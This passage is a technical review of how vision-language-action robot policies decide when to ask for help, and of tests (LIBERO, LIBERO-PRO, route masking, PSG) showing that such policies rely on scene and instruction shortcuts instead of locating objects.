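Questions take up the user's time and attention. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75% success, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the runs. An owner who had to answer that often might prefer to do the chore without the robot. People may also stop paying attention to the questions, as with false alarms from glasses, and careless answers would undermine the success guarantee.

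Conformal prediction also treats all errors alike, whether the robot picks up the wrong mug or breaks an heirloom. A simple rule can take the cost into account. If p is the probability that the robot's best option is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The robot should ask if

(1 − p) · C_error > C_question

assuming that the answer settles the matter. Suppose a question takes five seconds of the owner's time and fetching the wrong mug wastes 40. With p = 0.48, acting costs 0.52 × 40 = 20.8 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. With p = 0.95 it costs two seconds, so the robot should act. If the owner doesn't mind which mug the robot takes, an error costs nothing and there is no reason to ask. A web agent can often undo a click, so it should ask less often than a robot, except before a payment or a deletion.

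The robot can also look before it asks. If a look settles the matter with probability r, and the robot asks only when the look fails, looking first is cheaper when

C_look < r · C_question

If a kettle half hides the mug, a three-second look might work 80% of the time (r = 0.8). Since 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is more than the three seconds the look takes, the robot should look first. If two identical mugs are in plain view, r is close to zero, so the robot should ask straight away.

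Both rules depend on realistic probabilities. If the model assigns its choice a probability of 95% but such choices are right only 80% of the time, acting loses an average of eight seconds instead of the calculated two, and the robot should have asked.

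## Testing whether the instruction and the view drive the behaviour

Asking a question or taking a second look helps only if the result changes what the robot does. Training data can contain shortcuts, which are regularities that let a model succeed without using the intended input. A robot that has learned one can finish a task without using the instruction, or reach the right spot without locating the object there. The timer that did well on the cooking tests without any video relied on a shortcut.

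An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut that also works in the test. If the mug is at the left end of the counter in every demonstration and in the test, a robot that finds the mug and a robot that always reaches left will score the same. A counterfactual test distinguishes them by changing one thing, such as the instruction or the mug's position, and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should.

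### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks Agouzoul used to measure the effect of delay. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the arm picks up a black bowl from different places, and in Object it puts different groceries in a basket. Goal has ten tasks in a single scene, and each task in Long has two parts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that an ordinary LIBERO score reveals little. A model with no robot pretraining scored 97.4%, and one pretrained on robot data and image-text data scored 97.2%. On CALVIN, a simulated test with unfamiliar surroundings, the pretrained model completed an average of 4.09 tasks in a row out of five, while the model without robot pretraining completed 3.67.

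LIBERO-PRO alters the original tasks by changing an object's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task requested or the surroundings. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) distinguish nuisance changes, such as a paraphrase, which leave the correct movement the same, from counterfactual changes, which require a different movement. They tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Swapping objects or requesting a new task lowered success by at least 42 points in every suite. Both changes lowered it more than new wording or a new appearance did, a difference that an average over all the changes would hide.

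### Removing the instruction

The simplest test is to remove the instruction. If experimenters remove it only at test time, the model may fail just because it never saw such an input in training. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second model without instructions, which shows how well a policy can perform from images alone.

On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the normal model 47.8%. With 50 runs per task, a gap that small could be due to chance. The task could usually be inferred from the scene, because the training data contained many scenes but few tasks.

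The results on LIBERO show when the instruction starts to matter:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Each scene in the first three suites is used for only one task, but the ten tasks in Goal share a scene. A policy that guesses the task in Goal should succeed about one time in ten, and the success rate was almost exactly that.

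Lian and colleagues also trained models with and without instructions on recordings of real robots, then tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions averaged a 55.2% success rate. A visual shortcut can therefore work well on familiar scenes but fail almost every time when their appearance changes.

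### How much the instruction can add

Information theory puts a limit on how much a model can learn from the instruction:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a once the view v is known. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the view, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the action as well. H(ℓ | a, v) can't be negative, so the instruction can add at most H(ℓ | v).

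If n tasks are equally likely in a scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ n bits. With one task per scene it is zero, so the instruction can add nothing. With two equally likely tasks it is one bit, and with the ten tasks of LIBERO Goal it is about 3.3 bits. These are upper limits on what the instruction can add. For example, "put the mug in the dishwasher" and "put the mug in the sink" begin with the same reach, so the instruction adds nothing during that reach, even if the two tasks are equally common.

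Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive what this means for training. If L is the lowest loss a policy can reach with the view and the instruction, and L_v the lowest it can reach with the view alone, then

L ≤ L_v ≤ L + H(ℓ | v)

Suppose 95% of the recordings with a certain counter in view are about the mug and 5% are about the kettle. H(ℓ | v) is then about 0.29 bits, so ignoring the instruction raises a policy's loss by at most 0.29 bits on average. This imbalance is common because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction.

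The same argument works with the view and the instruction exchanged. The view can add at most H(a | ℓ) of information about the action, which is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known. If the mug was in the same place in every recording of "pick up the mug", the instruction nearly determines the movement, and training does little to make the model find the mug in the image. LIBERO Goal therefore requires a policy to use the instruction but not to locate the object.

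Neither limit proves that a trained model will use the shortcut. A policy that reads the instruction and finds the mug fits the same recordings equally well, so only a test outside those recordings can show which policy the model learned.

### Changing the request and moving the object

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran such tests on six VLAs, using five tasks from LIBERO Object. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because a low success rate alone wouldn't show whether the robot chose the wrong object or chose the right one and dropped it.

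In one test they kept a familiar scene and asked for a different object in it, for example the butter in a scene where the robot had always picked up the soup. They chose scenes in which the butter was not where it had been in the butter demonstrations. The gripper could then close in three telling places: at the soup, at the butter's old place or on the butter itself. In the other test they swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction. The table gives the share of runs:

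| Model | New request: went to the scene's usual target | New request: went to the requested object's old place | Object moved: reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 79% | 21% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly followed a *scene shortcut*, repeating the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. The three π models mostly followed an *instruction shortcut*, using the instruction to choose where to go but going to where the requested object used to be. Removing the instruction would expose the scene shortcut but miss the instruction shortcut, because a π model would behave differently without its instruction.

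Two research groups measured how often the released π0.5 model succeeded after objects had swapped places, and their results agree closely. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 46.6% on Spatial, 18.2% on Object and 34.2% on Goal, and Zhang and colleagues report 45.2%, 16.6% and 33.2%.

### Familiar words in new layouts

A policy can also link a word to a direction of movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* tests for this with a coffee-making task in which a red object and a blue one stand at the top and bottom of the scene. The robot had seen every object, position and word in training, so it knew the necessary movements, but the test combined the instructions and layouts in new ways. Since there were only two objects, guessing would be right half the time:

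| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on the spatial instructions and 5% on the ones that named a colour. A policy unaffected by the words would average about 50% across the two colours, so the 5% score shows that the words did affect the movement. In training, "red" was paired with a downward reach, and the robot still reached down when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 usually took the upper object, which happened to be correct for "top" and "red".

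Another task tested the order of steps. The models had learned to pack a burger and then either fries or a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded 5% of the time, GR00T-N1.6 15% and Being-H0.5 0%, compared with 40% to 75% for the learned sequences. The robots tended to start with the burger, as every training sequence had.

The problem also appeared on a real SO101 arm with π0.5, which the researchers had trained further on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When they moved a fruit to a new position, the arm reached for places it had learned in training. Because 100 demonstrations is a small number, the result doesn't show that π0.5 would do the same after broader training.

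### Instructions that retrieve a learned movement

Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 does when it fails. They altered LIBERO tasks in 381 ways and labelled each run by hand. In 69% of the runs, the robot performed a movement it had learned for some task, usually the original one. In 27%, it did what the altered task required, or nearly did, and in only 4% did its movements follow no recognisable plan. GR00T-N1.7 repeated learned behaviour in 73% of its runs. The π0.5 results fit Hou and colleagues' finding that the model often completed the original task under an invalid instruction.

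When Chen and colleagues shifted an object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the robot wasn't simply replaying recorded coordinates. They then combined a swap with a shift, so that a different object stood near the requested object's old place. In all nine such runs, the arm adjusted to the shifted object, although it was the wrong one. A kitchen robot like this, asked for a mug, might pick up a sugar bowl standing near the mug's usual place.

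Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5's choice of task depends on its internal state by replacing the processed image and instruction inside the model with those from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the replacement also removed the model's current view. The internal state therefore influences where the arm goes, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the image.

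### Cutting one route inside the model

Zhang and colleagues separated two routes by which the instruction can affect movement in π0.5. In the first, the visual tokens take in information from the instruction, for instance linking the word "butter" to the part of the image that shows it, and the action expert then reads those tokens. In the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. A mask can block either route while the image and the instruction stay the same.

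Attention measurements had already suggested that π0.5 located the moved objects. The model's attention from an object's name to that object's part of the image was 6.4 times its attention to an average part, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times for the four other models measured this way. But attention to an object doesn't prove that the model uses it to guide the arm, so the researchers also masked the routes.

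The table shows 200 runs per condition with the requested object moved:

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column excludes some reaches. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood in a place the robot had learned for other tasks, so Zhang and colleagues didn't count reaches there. π0.5 therefore has 29 reaches in this column but 42 (21%) in the earlier comparison, and completed tasks can outnumber reaches.

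Blocking the route through the image eliminated π0.5's reaches to the moved object, so the model was using the image. Blocking the direct route more than doubled those reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm back to the object's usual place. With the object in its usual place, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route. Both routes lead the arm to the same place in that case, so an ordinary test can't show that they conflict.

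This is much stronger evidence than a success rate, because it identifies which part of the computation causes the error. The two routes aren't perfectly separated, though, because the instruction tokens have already taken in information from the image, so the direct route also carries some visual information. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches under the strict count, and its attention didn't follow moved objects. Two policies that make the same mistake may therefore need different repairs.

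### Correcting a finished policy

Zhang and colleagues turned the masks into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, π0.5 predicts a velocity v, and PSG also calculates the velocity with each route blocked. Subtracting these from v gives the contribution of the route through the image, v_g, and that of the direct route, v_d. The corrected velocity is

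ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Take one number in the movement, where positive values lead towards the moved butter. Suppose v is −0.3, so the arm is heading for the old place. Without the image route v would be −0.4, and without the direct route +0.1. Then v_g = −0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.1 and v_d = −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, which gives

ṽ = −0.3 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6

and the plan turns towards the butter.

When objects were moved in LIBERO Object, PSG raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Some of these runs overlapped with those used to choose the weights 5 and 1. On runs that shared neither a task nor a starting position with them, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, so the gain is real but may be smaller on new tasks. PSG also depends on what the model already detects. With PSG, the robot reached the milk in 46 more of 50 runs, but there was no gain for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't direct the model's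 attention to the right bottle.

The table compares PSG with three other methods. CAG also corrects a finished policy, while RSS and APT require training. The last two columns are averages over Spatial, Object and Goal:

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects moved | New request in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
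| APT | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |

CAG compares the model's prediction with one made without the instruction and amplifies the difference. This strengthens both routes, including the one that leads to the object's old place. When a can of soup was moved, CAG reduced reaches to the can from 21 to 5 in 50 runs, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the can's old place. Increasing the instruction's influence on a policy can therefore make it worse at finding the object.

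RSS has the best results after both kinds of change, but it still fails more than half the time. PSG also takes longer to compute, about 0.25 seconds per chunk instead of 0.16, so the robot acts on older images. All these results come from one simulated arm.

### Changing what the policy learns from

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They made most of these by mirroring a LIBERO scene, replaying the mirrored movement and keeping the successful runs. They also trained the model on each original demonstration together with its altered version. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5's success rate rose from 36% to 59% after a swap and from 21% to 28% on newly requested tasks.

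Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, and training on matched pairs added another two to five points in three of the suites. Adding more of the original demonstrations didn't have the same effect. With between 25% and 100% of them, success after a swap or a new request stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

The altered scenes also have to look different from the originals. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. The model then had two contradictory movements for nearly the same image, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

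The method was also tested on a real UR5e arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy. A policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and training on matched pairs raised it to 35. The difference between 3 and 30 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 30 and 35 could be. This is the best evidence that a remedy works outside simulation, but it covers only one arm and simple tasks.

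Training a policy on more varied positions doesn't teach it every distinction. All the instructions in LIBERO Spatial are about moving a bowl. After this training, π0.5 was better at putting the bowl in a newly requested place, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

LangForce aims to make better use of existing recordings. It adds 64 tokens that pass information from the VLM to the part that generates movement. During training, these tokens sometimes have access only to the images and sometimes also to the instruction. An extra reward trains them to carry information about the instruction that the images don't provide. The method raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm picking up four kinds of vegetable, Lian and colleagues measured 97 successes in 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the same model without the method. With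 a block in a new colour, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 7, too small a difference to show which is better.

Xu and colleagues train the policy in two stages. It first learns possible movements from images alone, then learns to choose among them based on the instruction, usually using a separate half of the data. By the second stage, the policy has already learned whatever the images can predict, so it can improve only by using the words.

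Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which guards against the scene shortcut. Chen and colleagues' data guard against the instruction shortcut by varying the scene under one instruction. A kitchen robot would need both kinds of data, so its recordings should include requests for each of two mugs on the same counter, and the same requests after someone has rearranged it.

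### What 105 papers tested

Guo and colleagues looked at how researchers support their claims about language in robots and other embodied agents. They recorded five kinds of evidence, and a paper could provide several:

| Evidence in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A traceable route from the words to the part of the agent that uses them | 105 (100%) |
| A change to the language-based part, with a measured effect on behaviour | 97 (92.4%) |
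| A check of that part's content against the scene or the agent's abilities | 76 (72.4%) |
| An observed outcome that changed a later action | 30 (28.6%) |
| A matched comparison that addresses the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |

The first figure is 100% because Guo and colleagues included only papers with such a route. The 28.6% covers changed actions, not successful recoveries. One author led the coding. The papers aren't a representative sample, so the percentages don't describe the whole field.

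The high figure for matched comparisons is compatible with the failures on LIBERO-PRO. A comparison in familiar scenes can show that a language component helps there, but the same component may still send the arm to the wrong place when the mug moves. Success can also depend on another component. Guo and colleagues cite CogACT, a VLA with a separate movement module, whose success rate changed substantially when that module was replaced and the vision-language part stayed the same.

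### Checking a grounding claim

For the mug instruction, a small test could expose several shortcuts. A blue mug and a white one sit on the counter, one beside a kettle and the other beside a toaster. The mugs can swap places, the appliances can swap places, and the instruction can ask for "the mug by the kettle" or "the mug by the toaster", which makes eight combinations. A robot that always reaches left gets four right. So does one that always takes the blue mug, and so does one that has learned to go left for "kettle" and right for "toaster". Moving only the mugs would miss this last shortcut, because the mug by the kettle would always be on the same side.

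These questions help in judging a published claim:

1. What does a policy trained without the instruction score on the same test, and what does one without the camera score?
2. Does each scene allow several instructions, and does each instruction appear in scenes that require different movements?
3. Do the researchers report changes that require a new movement separately from changes in wording or colour?
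4. Which object did the robot go to first, and did it then fail to grip or place it?
5. If the claim is about one component, did the researchers change that component and keep the rest of the system the same? Which other explanations remain?
6. If the robot is said to correct itself, did anyone observe a better result, or only a new plan or a second attempt?
7. Did the check use a simulator's exact positions, a sensor or a person's judgement?
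8. How many attempts did a physical robot make? With 15 successes in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.
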